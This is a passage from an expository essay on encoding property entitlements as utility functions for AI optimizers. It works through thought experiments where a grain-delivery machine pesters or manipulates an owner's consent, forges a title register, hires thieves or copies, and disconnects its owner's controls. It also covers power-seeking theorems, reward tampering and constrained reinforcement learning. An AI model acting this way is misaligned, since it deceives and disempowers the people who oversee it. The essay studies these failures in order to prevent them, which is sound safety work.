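This dilemma mostly doesn't arise for entitlement. If the gangster pays with his own money, the barista is entitled to it, however selfish the gangster's motives. Under Nozick's definition, entitlement depends on how a holding passed from one person to another, and people's beliefs matter mainly for deciding whether there was consent or fraud. So Hurley's argument gives us no reason to expect a ranking of histories to produce wrong verdicts about Ana's grain. The doubt is still about whether the ranking explains why taking is wrong.

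### Writing down the reasons

Dietrich and List have a formal way to represent what two theories disagree about when their verdicts are the same. They object that an ordinary ranking is uninformative even where it exists. If someone asks why Ben should leave the grain alone and we answer that leaving it is better, she can reasonably ask what makes it better. They therefore represent a theory by two components:

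- a function N, which specifies the properties that matter in each situation K;
- a weighing relation, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others.

Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in situation K. Then x is permissible exactly when N(x, K) outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every available option y.

Suppose Ben can either leave Ana's 2 units of grain or take them without asking. On one theory, the only relevant property of an act is that it takes something from a person who is entitled to it and hasn't agreed. On another, it is that the act adds a theft to the agent's own record. On a third, it is that the act disobeys God, who happens to forbid exactly these takings. On each theory, taking the grain has the relevant property and leaving it doesn't. If acts without the property rank above acts with it, all three theories forbid the taking,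 but for different reasons.

A theory's weighing relation matters as much as its list of relevant properties. A theory that minimizes rights violations and one that forbids them all can have the same list, but if every option violates some right, the first permits the option with the fewest violations and the second permits none of them.

Dietrich and List also describe an "entitlement satisfaction" theory, under which a planner should maximize the number of people who get at least the welfare they are entitled to. Despite its name, it differs greatly from Nozick's theory. Suppose, with grain standing in for welfare, that Ana is entitled to 6 units, Ben to 4 and Cara to 1, and raiders have left Ben with 3 and Cara with none. Only Ana has what she is entitled to. If the planner takes 2 of her units and gives one each to Ben and Cara, the number of people who have what they are entitled to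 rises from one to two, so the theory requires the taking. Satisfying entitlements is a goal for the planner, and Ana's refusal would have no special standing.

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar phenomenon in science, called underdetermination, in which two theories fit all possible observations but explain them differently. Some philosophers of science think that nothing important depends on the choice between such theories, and Dreier takes a similar attitude to moral theories. Dietrich and List answer that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree, because the theories differ over reasons. Marius Baumann has also written about consequentializing and underdetermination, and Hurley counts him among the philosophers who argue that a consequentialized theory distorts or impoverishes the original explanation.

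However, we can't use the formalism to tell which reasons are genuine. If we allow every logically possible property, we can represent any verdicts at all by using properties such as "being option x in situation K". Dietrich and List conclude that one has to decide beforehand which properties could plausibly be reasons. We can use their notation to record that one builder cares about Ana's title and another about the machine's record, but we need moral argument to choose between these reasons.

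### Does Ben owe it to Ana?

Ben owes it to Ana to leave her grain alone. She can release him from this duty, and if something more important justifies taking the grain anyway, he owes her compensation. A rule can protect something of Ana's without giving her a right of this kind. Suppose the village forbids people to cut down an old oak in her yard because everybody enjoys looking at it. People don't owe it to her to obey, she can't give Ben permission to fell the tree, and somebody who has to fell it in an emergency need not pay her for the village's loss. To capture Ana's right to her grain and not merely a rule about grain, a ranking of histories should reproduce Ben's duty to her, her power to release him from it, and the compensation he owes if he justifiably takes the grain.

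The first question is whether the ranking explains *owing*. It easily gives the verdict that taking is wrong, because every taking lowers the score. But a lower score doesn't show whether anyone has a complaint, since felling an oak could lower it too. Suppose a broken hatch means that the machine must take a unit from either Ana or Cara. Both histories score −1. If the machine takes Ana's unit, she has a complaint and Cara doesn't, but the total would be the same if it had taken Cara's. Keeping a separate score for each victim would add their names, but a name still wouldn't show that someone has a complaint, because the rule about the oak could name Ana too.

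*Waiver* comes closer. A utility can subtract 1 for a taking without Ana's consent and nothing for a taking with it, whatever Ben, Cara or a majority of the village say. This reproduces her power to waive the duty, which she doesn't have over the oak. That power is good but not conclusive evidence that people owe the duty to her. If Ana were a small child, her guardian might be the one who could agree to a sale of her grain, but Ben would still owe Ana a duty not to steal it. The same entry in the utility would also fit a safety rule under which the machine may move grain only after a technician presses a button, and the technician need not be the person the rule protects.

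Kantsequentialism has particular trouble with refusals. As Portmore defines it, you treat someone as a mere means only if she hasn't consented and can reasonably refuse. He thinks Juan can reasonably refuse a severe headache that would spare several other people mild ones, but not one that would save their lives, because each of them has so much more at stake. By the same standard, it would hardly be reasonable for Ana to refuse to give up one of her 6 units to keep a stranger alive. Taking the unit against her will wouldn't treat her as a mere means, so this constraint wouldn't forbid it. On the entitlement theory, she can refuse without a reason as strong as the stranger's. To get the same result, Portmore would have to start from respect for people's titles, which would make the title part of the explanation from the beginning.

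Portmore's approach does offer some guidance when consent is unclear. In one of his examples, Lupe says she promises to vote for a candidate, but she is so drunk that there is no fact of the matter about whether she has promised. If she then doesn't vote for him, a ban on breaking promises gives no definite verdict. Portmore suggests that she should aim to make it definitely true that she has broken no promise, and weigh this aim against her others. Similarly, if a drunken Ana says that the machine may take 2 units of grain, it could aim for a history in which it has definitely taken nothing without consent, and so leave the grain where it is. This verdict is sensible, but an entitlement theory could also support it by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the grain.

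*Compensation* is the hardest feature to reproduce. It arises only if the theory allows exceptions. Philosophers who follow Judith Jarvis Thomson say that someone *infringes* a constraint whenever he does what it rules out, and *violates* it only if he also acts wrongly. Suppose Ben takes one of Ana's units to save a starving stranger, and that this infringes her right without violating it. Saving the stranger adds 10 to his utility and the taking subtracts 1, so the total is 9. The next day Ben has a spare unit of his own, which would bring a benefit of 1 to Ana or 3 to Cara, who is hungrier. Yesterday's taking lowers the utility of every option by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking, and Ben ought to give the unit to Cara. The utility includes a deduction for the taking, but Ana receives no compensation.

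The builder can correct this by subtracting, say, 5 for every day the debt remains unpaid. Giving the unit to Ana now scores 1, and giving it to Cara scores 3 − 5 = −2. The builder must also record who owes the debt. If a neighbour gives Ana a unit, her store is as full as before, but Ben still owes her a unit unless the neighbour meant to pay for him.

Portmore's remarks about regret don't provide this. He says that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still regret it, because keeping it was one of the aims she ought to have. But Ben could equally regret that the wind had scattered Ana's grain. He owes her a unit only because he took it. We also can't use Portmore's solution to the poison case, which was to ignore who had poisoned whom and save the larger number. If Ben ate 2 of Ana's units and a raider took one each from Cara and Eve, Ben should give his 2 spare units to Ana, even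 though he could make good two people's losses by giving one each to Cara and Eve. Ana comes first because her claim is against Ben, while Cara's and Eve's are against the raider, and not because Ben should keep his own moral record clean.

A builder can therefore get all of the verdicts with a penalty for taking, an exception for consent and a charge for unpaid debts. A utility function could include the first of these without the others. On the entitlement theory, all three depend on the fact that the grain is Ana's. That is why Ben may not take it, why she is the one who can let him, and why he has to make it up to her if he takes it in an emergency. A utility calculated from a register of titles and debts preserves this connection, but then the register explains the verdicts, and the ranking is again Hurley's fifth wheel, adding nothing to the explanation.

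This suggests a working definition on which an encoded entitlement *keeps its normative character* when permission must come from Ana or someone entitled to speak for her, a justified taking must leave a debt to her, and her title is the reason the encoding contains both rules. We can check the first two requirements by comparing the scores of histories that differ only in who agreed or who was repaid. Comparing scores cannot check the third, because a builder who cares only about the machine's clean record might write the same function. We would have to ask what would lead the builder to change it. A builder who penalized theft because the grain is Ana's would keep the penalty for thefts that nobody ever discovers, but one who penalized theft because it upsets people would have no reason to.

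## What an optimizer does with an encoded entitlement

Comparing scores tests a utility function only on histories that somebody thought to compare. An optimizer, a system that searches for the action or plan with the highest expected utility, also evaluates histories that nobody listed. If one of these scores higher than all the listed ones, the optimizer will try to bring it about, even if the function gives the right verdict on every listed case.

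### Preferences about future states

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished preferences about future states from all other preferences. An agent with the first kind chooses between plans by the state of the world after the plan is over, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes wanted to know how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off or change its goals. If the system's only preference is that humans *eventually end up* in control, it could take control now and give it back later. A preference that humans *remain* in control rules this out. Entitlement also needs the second kind of preference, because a machine that takes Ana's grain and returns it in time still leaves the right final state.

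Byrnes first called the second kind "preferences over trajectories" but dropped the name after commenters found it confusing. One objected that a preference over whole histories is still a preference about consequences in the physical world, and perhaps the purest form of consequentialism. Byrnes replied that even a rule against turning left at this moment can be written as a ranking of histories, where all those in which the agent breaks the rule tie for last place.

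Both points are correct, because "over histories" only specifies what a ranking may depend on. A count of the machine's violations today and a count of its violations over the next ten years are both utilities over histories, but the second gives the machine a reason to influence ten years of events. Byrnes thinks this difference matters most for behaviour. He expects that an agent optimizing the state of the world in ten years will seek power almost regardless of what it prefers, and that an agent optimizing only what it is doing right now will not look goal-seeking at all.

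Another commenter pointed out that future states contain records of the past. If somebody records every event in a logbook as it happens, a preference about the book's contents in ten years could replace a preference about the events themselves, as long as the book is accurate. Byrnes considered two extremes. If the agent can alter the book, it will, like any other agent pursuing a future state. If nobody can alter the book, it is more helpful to describe the agent as having preferences about history, with the book as a detail of its design. An agent that values the entries may therefore behave identically to one that values the events until it becomes easy to falsify an entry.

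A critic urged Byrnes to write "humans remain in control" as a formula for a toy environment, expecting that strong optimization would find unwanted ways to score well. Byrnes answered that he was only rebutting the claim that such approaches are doomed, not offering a finished plan. The grain store is simple enough to try what the critic asked for. Suppose a machine gets 10 for delivering 2 of Ana's units to a hungry neighbour and loses 100 if it takes them without valid consent. The four cases below are thought experiments with invented numbers. They show what a function recommends, but don't measure what any existing system does.

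### Getting Ana to agree

Taking the grain scores 10 − 100 = −90 and leaving it scores 0. The machine can also ask for it. If one polite request has a 20% chance of success, asking once has an expected score of 2. If asking every 15 minutes until midnight raises the chance to 90%, the expected score is 9, so the machine keeps asking.

The penalty for theft does not affect this comparison, because valid consent removes it. Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 would not protect Ana any further from being pestered, since only the definition of valid consent protects her.

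The result may be acceptable under the entitlement theory, since persistence isn't fraud and human fundraisers persist too. If Ana's weary agreement counts as a valid gift, the encoded utility matches the theory exactly. Perhaps the rule seemed adequate only because people eventually get tired of asking.

An optimizer can also combine steps that look harmless separately. Without using force or lying, the machine might buy all the medicine in the village from willing sellers, wait until Ana's child falls ill, and then offer her medicine for grain. Whether the last exchange is just depends on details that Nozick didn't settle, and a builder who tested the utility only on single gifts and sales wouldn't have had to consider the question.

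A comment on Byrnes's proposal identifies the general problem. Suppose a machine's utility is highest if its owner doesn't press the off-switch, lower if she presses it and the machine turns off, and lowest if she presses it and the machine stays on. The machine then has a reason to stop her from pressing it. This ranking rewards a match between her action and the machine's, whereas she wants pressing the switch to *cause* the shutdown. A penalty for taking without consent has the same flaw, because the machine can avoid it either by making only the transfers Ana wants or by changing what she wants.

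One repair is to count Ana's agreement only if the machine did nothing to influence it beyond answering her questions truthfully. The utility must then include a causal model of her decision. This test also invalidates agreements won through much ordinary salesmanship, so it is stricter than Nozick's.

Another repair uses Stuart Armstrong's "indifference" method, developed for off-switches, which adjusts a utility so that the machine does equally well whichever way a decision goes. The builder could award 10 when Ana refuses and the machine leaves her grain alone. A yes and a no would then be worth the same, so once the machine had asked, it would gain nothing by pressing her. But the adjustment has to match the whole difference between the two answers. If her agreement would also save the machine a journey that lowers its utility by 0.1, the machine again has a reason to press her.

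### Evidence of title

Now suppose the machine's score comes from the register of titles, and that altering an entry costs the machine 1.

| Option | Score based on events | Score based on the register |
|---|---|---|
| leave the grain | 0 | 0 |
| take it and record this truthfully | −90 | −90 |
| take it and alter the register | −91 | 9 |

The two functions agree whenever the register is accurate, so no test with accurate records can distinguish them. Given the third option, a machine scored on the register takes the grain. Under the entitlement theory, the forged entry doesn't change who owns the grain.

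Locking the register would stop this, but the machine can also gain from incomplete records. The sack with the torn label has a 3% chance of being Ana's. If the machine can check whose it is first, and leaves it if it is hers, that plan is worth 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 under either function. Sending the sack unchecked is worth 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 7 if the penalty depends on who really owns it, and 10 if the penalty applies only when the register lists the sack as Ana's. A machine with the first penalty would therefore give up as much as 2.7 to find out, while a machine with the second does better by 0.3 if it leaves the label torn and sends the sack.

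Independent records help deter forgery. If altering each record lowers the optimizer's utility by 1, having to alter eleven outweighs a gain of 10, but outweighing a gain of 50 would require more than fifty records. Copies on one server may count as a single record, because one intrusion can change them all. The commenter who proposed the logbook doubted that anyone could secretly and consistently change every trace of an event, but that is reassuring only if the score depends on all of those traces.

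A more thorough repair has the machine judge each plan by what it currently expects to happen. Byrnes imagines Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest and turns down a device that would make her believe she had saved it. She judges the offer by her present understanding, according to which the forest would still be gone. Similarly, a machine with the event-based score can foresee that it would have taken Ana's grain whatever the register showed afterwards. However, Sally and a colleague may differ slightly on what saving the rainforest means, and unusual cases can reveal the difference. A machine's concept of taking could differ from Ana's in the same way.

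Getting a learner to adopt the event-based score is also difficult if its rewards come from the register. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts a well-known example from 2017, in which researchers rewarded a simulated agent for keeping down the number of *visibly* unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Its reward depended on evidence, and changing the evidence was easier than watering the tomatoes. The agent was very simple, but this is a measured case of the failure in the table.

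### Contractors and copies

The machine could also pay somebody else to steal the grain. If the fee is 2 and the utility penalizes only the machine's own thefts, this scores 10 − 2 = 8, which is better than leaving the grain alone.

The register would show that neither the contractor nor the neighbour had title to the grain, even though the machine's own count of violations stayed at zero. Nozick's definition doesn't settle what the machine, or its owner, owes Ana. Answering that question requires a principle about complicity, and a plausible one would make whoever ordered a theft share the thief's debt.

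Counting everybody's violations would deter the machine from hiring a thief, but it would also give the machine a reason, once again, to seize one unit to stop five thefts. A narrower rule counts only the machine's own takings and those it commissions.

| Whose takings count | Hire a thief for a fee of 2? | Seize one unit to stop five thefts by raiders? |
|---|---|---|
| the machine's own | 8 against 0: hire | −100 against 0: refrain |
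| everyone's | −92 against 0: refrain | −100 against −500: seize |
| the machine's own and those it commissions | −92 against 0: refrain | −100 against 0: refrain |

The third rule gives the right answer in both cases, but the definition of "commissions" now matters as much as the definition of "consent" did. Paying Ben to rob Ana clearly counts. Selling him a crowbar, or truthfully mentioning that her hatch is unlocked, is less clear. If the rule covers only explicit requests, an optimizer has a reason to hint instead of asking.

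If a copy of the machine counts as a different agent, the machine can start one without the penalty and let it steal. If the builder instead treats all copies as one agent and adds up their violations, the machine will steal to prevent more thefts by its copies. Suppose five copies elsewhere are about to take one unit each, and this machine can stop them by seizing one of Ana's. It compares −100 with −500 and seizes the unit. It is better to keep the copies separate and penalize a machine, at the time it acts, for starting or instructing a copy that it expects to steal.

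Byrnes gives a similar answer to the worry that a machine might build a successor without its restrictions. The machine would evaluate the plan to build such a successor, and the plan would score badly. He grants that this doesn't cover a successor the machine builds carelessly or by accident.

### Gaining control to avoid violations

Suppose Cara owns the machine and can change its instructions from a distance. On each of the next 1,000 days, there is a 1% chance that a faulty instruction will make the machine take one unit of somebody's grain. The expected total is 10 violations, with a penalty of 1,000. The machine can prevent all of them by disconnecting Cara's controls today.

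| What the utility counts | Leave Cara in control | Disconnect her | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| all future takings of grain | −1,000 | 0 | disconnect |
| the same, and disconnecting Cara as a taking | −1,000 | −100 | disconnect |
| violations weighted 1, ⅓, ⅑ and so on, including the disconnection | −0.5 | −100 | leave |
| today's violations only, including the disconnection | 0 | −100 | leave |

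The first function omits the machine, which is itself one of Cara's holdings. Disconnecting her takes it from her without her agreement, which violates her entitlement. Adding the machine to the register isn't enough, because a function that adds up all of the machine's violations ranks committing one now above allowing more later, as with the faulty update.

The declining weights restore the right answer in this example. But if the machine could persuade Cara to sign away her controls, and her consent would be valid, it would save 0.5 by doing so, because nobody would then lose anything without agreeing to it. This reason to persuade her, like the duty to report a fault, comes from giving later violations some weight, so counting only today's violations removes both.

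According to a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, training may give language models a preference for remaining honest as well as for being honest now. The comment argues that the preference for remaining honest leads to the familiar incentives to protect oneself and gain influence, unless other preferences that aren't about the future override them.

Even the last function in the table is safe only if nothing else in the utility outweighs it. Suppose each of the 1,000 days also brings a delivery worth 10, and there is a 5% chance that Cara will switch the machine off for good tonight. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, so a penalty of 100 for disconnecting her is too small to deter the machine, even though its future violations don't affect the decision. Thorstad calls this kind of case "rapid swamping", where an agent can achieve enough of some goal to outweigh the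 harm of disempowering people. To prevent it, the builder must again limit or discount the value of deliveries.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The fourth case is an instance of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He argued that some means, such as acquiring resources, help to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state s as

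POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function that depends only on the state, V(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total of rewards obtainable from s, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being switched off for ever has power ½. Being able to choose between two states in which to stay has power ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

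The main theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and an agent that always knows which state it is in and maximizes its average reward per step. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns of behaviour available to the agent. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn D′ into all or part of D. Any other pattern that could be best for some reward function must not share any states with the patterns in D or D′.

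The numbers in any reward function can be rearranged among the states. By the theorem, there are at least as many rearrangements for which only D contains an optimal pattern as there are for which only D′ does. If the agent can stay in at least two states other than "off", then for at least some reward functions, more rearrangements make it optimal to avoid being switched off than to accept it, and for no reward function is the reverse true.

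Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. Suppose there are n ways to rearrange an agent's settings, and each turns every setting that leads the agent to choose A over B into one that leads it to choose B over A. If all the resulting settings are different, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In their example, Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and these outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Dying is best in two of the six possible orders, and surviving to eat a fruit is best in the other four.

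Turner also applied this kind of counting to histories, where the result depends heavily on what the histories contain. Suppose the grain machine first either keeps or gives up its controls, and then pushes a lever twice, choosing between two levers each time. If it has kept control, each push puts the grain on Ana's side or Ben's. Otherwise the machine can still push the levers, but they do nothing. Assume that nothing is random and that no two outcomes have the same utility.

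| What the utility may depend on | Outcomes after giving up control | Outcomes after keeping it | Share of arrangements that favour keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| the final state | 1 | 2 | ⅔ |
| everything the machine observes | 1 | 4 | ⅘ |
| everything it does and observes | 4 | 4 | ½ |

In Turner's example, an agent changes one of four pixels at each of 50 steps, unless its first action "kills" it. If it survives, it can reach 16 final pictures or about 3 × 10²⁹ sequences of observations, compared with one of each if it dies. When histories also include the agent's actions, survival and death allow the same number of histories, because a dead agent can still choose actions that have no effect.

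This explains why people cite Turner for opposite conclusions. A commenter on Byrnes's post reported that preferences over histories lead to more power-seeking than those over states. That claim is true in these examples if a history is a sequence of observations, but the tendency disappears if it is a sequence of actions and observations. The equal count also requires the same number of actions to be available everywhere, and Turner doesn't claim a general result for environments with randomness.

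An encoded entitlement belongs in the last row of the table because it depends on who did what. It may still give the machine a reason to seek control, since the count covers every way of assigning numbers to histories, and most of these reward something like random twitching. The sum of all future violations and the count of today's violations both depend on actions, yet in Cara's case a machine minimizing the first would disconnect her and one minimizing the second wouldn't. To predict what a machine will do, we have to examine its particular utility.

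For the same reason, the results about states don't show that a carefully chosen reward would lead to power-seeking. The theorems give every rearrangement equal weight, whereas designers usually try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others, which is what would matter to Cara. In 2023 Turner called his results about histories correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, because they treat rewards as goals. In practice, a reward mostly adjusts a neural network during training, and the network may not end up pursuing it.

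### From recommended plans to trained systems

Experiments with computer chess have measured the tendency to keep options open. When a chess program scored positions with random numbers, versions that searched further ahead still beat versions that searched less far. The deeper searches favoured moves that left the program with more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme number. However, having more legal moves in chess is very different from having control over an owner.

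Thorstad doubts that arguments like Bostrom's, or the theorems, show that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the fact that power is useful for a goal doesn't show that an agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it regardless of the harm to others. An encoded entitlement is meant to be a scruple of this kind, but in Cara's case, adding up violations over time turns the scruple into a reason to seize control.

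The failures in the experiments Thorstad discusses are modest. In one from 2022, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Similarly, if every delivery in a grain machine's training followed a recorded "yes" from Ana, the machine might learn to collect agreements instead of making deliveries, even if the utility its builder wrote down was perfect. Thorstad thinks such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

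He also asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood the unstated limits of the instruction. It is weak evidence about what a system would do while searching for high-scoring plans, since the model only had to answer a question.

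Thorstad's optimism also applies least to a machine with an encoded utility. He grants that designers could easily mis-specify rewards badly if they had to formalize them and build them into agents, and he relies instead on capable systems understanding ordinary instructions. Writing entitlement as a utility over histories means formalizing it. A language model might understand why Ana would object to being asked repeatedly for her grain until midnight, but if the utility gives her objection no weight, an optimizer will keep asking.

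## Keeping entitlement as a limit on choice instead

Since an optimizer searches for ways around whatever its utility penalizes, a builder might leave entitlement out of the utility. The machine would first discard every act that takes something without the owner's consent, then choose the remaining act with the highest utility. This is closer to what Nozick meant by a side constraint.

### Three rules for protecting Ana

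For each available act a, let v(a) be the number of units it takes without valid consent, and let b(a) be the benefit it brings. The builder could give the machine any of these rules:

- *Filter*: among the acts with v(a) = 0, choose one with the highest b(a).
- *Penalty*: choose an act with the highest b(a) − k × v(a).
- *Lexical priority*: find the acts with the lowest v(a), and use b(a) only to break ties.

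All three rules agree if title is certain, at least one act takes nothing, and every benefit lies between 0 and some limit below k. Under the penalty, any act that takes something then scores below 0, and every other act scores at least 0. The table shows what happens with k = 100, including when these conditions fail.

| Situation | Filter | Penalty | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy a unit (benefit 8) or take one of Ana's (benefit 10) | buy | buy | buy |
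| buy a unit (benefit 8) or take one of Ana's (benefit 150) | buy | take | buy |
| a jammed hatch must tip one of Ana's units into the river (benefit 0) or two into a hungry neighbour's store (benefit 120) | no permitted act | tip two | tip one |
| send a sack that is 3% likely to be Ana's (benefit 10) or leave it | leave | send | leave |

With the jammed hatch, the filter leaves the machine without instructions, so the builder has to add a fallback, such as taking as little as possible. The fallback is seldom needed if the filter covers only takings, because a machine that does nothing usually takes nothing. Similarly, the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lists a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and describes them as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". Claude can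 always comply with all of them by refusing. But entitlement also includes debts and promises. If a machine has promised the same unit to Ana and to Ben, it has to break at least one promise, and refusing to act breaks both.

The filter requires certainty, so the machine can't send the doubtful sack unless the builder chooses an acceptable risk. That choice brings back the problems with thresholds.

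### Limits on a whole policy

A machine that works for months needs a filter on policies as well as on single acts. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c for each state and action, and a limit ξ on the total. Leaving out discounting, the agent maximizes

E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ ξ,

where E is the expected value. In the grain store, the rewards r could count deliveries and the costs could count takings.

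Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common kinds of limit. These differ in whether they apply to each step or to the total, and in whether they must hold on average or with certainty. The table applies four of them to three plans for the grain machine, using 0.05 or 5% wherever a limit needs a number.

| Plan | Expected takings on each day | Expected takings in total | Chance of any taking | No taking, with certainty |
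|---|---|---|---|---|
| send one sack a day for 100 days, each independently 3% likely to be Ana's | allows | excludes (3) | excludes (95%) | excludes |
| accept a 4% chance of a fault that takes one unit a day for ten days | allows | excludes (0.4) | allows | excludes |
| draw lots, and rob Ana of one unit with probability 5% | allows | allows | allows | excludes |

The chance of at least one taking can't exceed the expected number of takings, so limiting the expected number also limits the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to define a cost over T + 1 steps, which is 1 − δ/(T + 1) for each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) for each safe one. If the expected undiscounted total cost is at most zero, the chance of any unsafe step is at most δ. The plan with the fault shows that the converse fails, because ten takings in one unlucky history count ten times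 toward the expected total but only once toward the chance.

The plan to draw lots is the most disturbing, because the machine would rob Ana deliberately. If robbing her is worth 10 and leaving her grain alone is worth 0, a limit of 0.05 on expected takings makes the best policy a lottery with a 5% chance of robbing her, for an expected benefit of 0.5. A fixed penalty λ can't reproduce that choice. Robbing Ana then scores 10 − λ, so the machine always robs her if λ is below 10 and never does if λ is above 10, while at exactly 10 every lottery scores the same.

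The machine's choices about the lottery also violate independence, one of the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. She should then prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The constrained machine chooses to leave the grain rather than rob Ana for certain, but it also chooses a 5% chance of robbing her over leaving the grain for certain.

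A limit on the total has another drawback when the machine can prevent its own later violations. In Cara's case, leaving her in control meant ten expected takings, and disconnecting her was a single violation. A limit of five on the total therefore rules out leaving her in control and permits disconnecting her. A limit on what the machine does today gives the opposite answer, as a side constraint requires. Anthropic's hard constraints likewise restrict what Claude itself does and are not goals to promote, so Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous biological weapons attack.

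### Improving a policy without breaking the rule

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps an agent's mission in the reward and states its obligations in a formal logic. A typical obligation requires one condition to hold until another becomes true, with probability at least λ. For the grain machine, this could be "with probability at least 95%, nothing is taken without consent until the delivery arrives". The paper considers only policies that assign one definite action to each state, so the agent cannot draw lots.

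Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find any policy that satisfies the obligation.
2. At a given state, calculate how well the current policy serves the mission and how likely it is to meet the condition.
3. For each available action, calculate the chance of meeting the condition if the agent takes that action now and then returns to its current policy.
4. Keep the actions for which this chance is at least λ. If the condition can no longer be met at all, keep every action.
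5. Switch to the remaining action that best serves the mission, if it is an improvement.
6. Repeat for all states until nothing changes.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm stops at a policy that no single permitted change of action would improve. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require several changes at once. In a test with four states, the algorithm raised the value of the mission from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible. In a grid with six states, it stopped at a suboptimal policy. Occasionally choosing a permitted action at random helped, but when the agent also had to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

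Once the machine has taken one of Ana's units, "nothing is taken until the delivery arrives" can't come true, so under step 4 the algorithm permits every action. The machine may then take her other five units if that helps the mission. Lexical priority would still protect them, as would a rule against taking anything *further*.

The same step can also remove too much. Suppose the road is clear with probability 98% and flooded otherwise. An honest delivery is certain to succeed if the road is clear and has a 50% chance if it is flooded. The plan succeeds 99% of the time, so it satisfies the obligation. But the algorithm applies the 95% threshold at every state where success is possible, and after a flood no action meets it.

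### Rescue agents with rules

A simulation by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, measured what a filter costs. A rescue vehicle moves around a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns it one victim, and every victim must be picked up within 45 units of time. The vehicle can carry two people. Entering a hazard always counts as a violation, and in one version of the experiment it also costs five extra units of time. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five types of agent on the same 1,000 random scenarios in each version:

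- The *Amoral* agent pursues the assigned victim and ignores everything else.
- The *Utilitarian* agent also makes detours to other victims whenever its utility rises.
- The *Deontic* agent pursues the assigned victim but avoids hazards.
- The *Utilitarian-Deontic* agent makes detours and avoids hazards.
- The *Dutiful* agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim in time.

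| Agent | Enters hazards? | Assigned victim saved, with time cost | Assigned victim saved, without time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | yes | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | never | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | never | low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | never | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When crossing hazards takes extra time, avoiding them helps, because the longer way round is often faster. When it doesn't, the rule makes the Deontic agent fail to save the assigned victim in 18.9% of scenarios, while the Amoral agent always succeeds. The Dutiful agent partly makes up for this by helping others. In this version it saved 1.54 people on average, compared with 1.36 for the Utilitarian-Deontic agent.

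The absence of violations mainly confirms that the program works as written. The Deontic agent replaces an action when a preferable one is available, so its rule resembles lexical priority more than a strict filter. Hazards also differ from holdings because nobody owns them, so nobody could let the vehicle through. The Dutiful agent's extra check is closer to entitlement because it treats the assignment as a commitment that limits what else the agent may do, much as a promise to deliver grain to Ana would.

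### Barrington's case for absolute constraints

Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that absolute constraints would make advanced systems safer even if absolutism is false as a moral theory. Suppose a system decides to kill millions of people. Either we want it to do this, or it is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as we want. Misalignment was much more likely before we learned of the decision, and it still is afterwards, so a ban should prevent far more disasters than good deeds. The argument is weaker for small takings. Many builders would want a machine to take one of Ana's units to save a starving stranger, so a decision to take it is poor evidence that the machine is misaligned.

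Barrington next imagines beings that turn resources into happiness much more efficiently than humans do. A system that maximizes welfare might replace us with them. Its designers could train it to believe that humans are more valuable, but a capable system may find evidence against a false belief or draw further false conclusions from it. A constrained system can believe that the replacement would be better and still refuse to carry it out. Similarly, the grain machine can accurately estimate what each delivery is worth, because nobody has to inflate the value of Ana's grain to protect it.

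Constraints would also stop a learning system from trying out disastrous acts, and they would make it easier to switch a system off. Armstrong's method requires the system to be exactly indifferent to whether the switch is pressed, but a constrained system may prefer that nobody presses it, as long as it has duties not to interfere and to comply.

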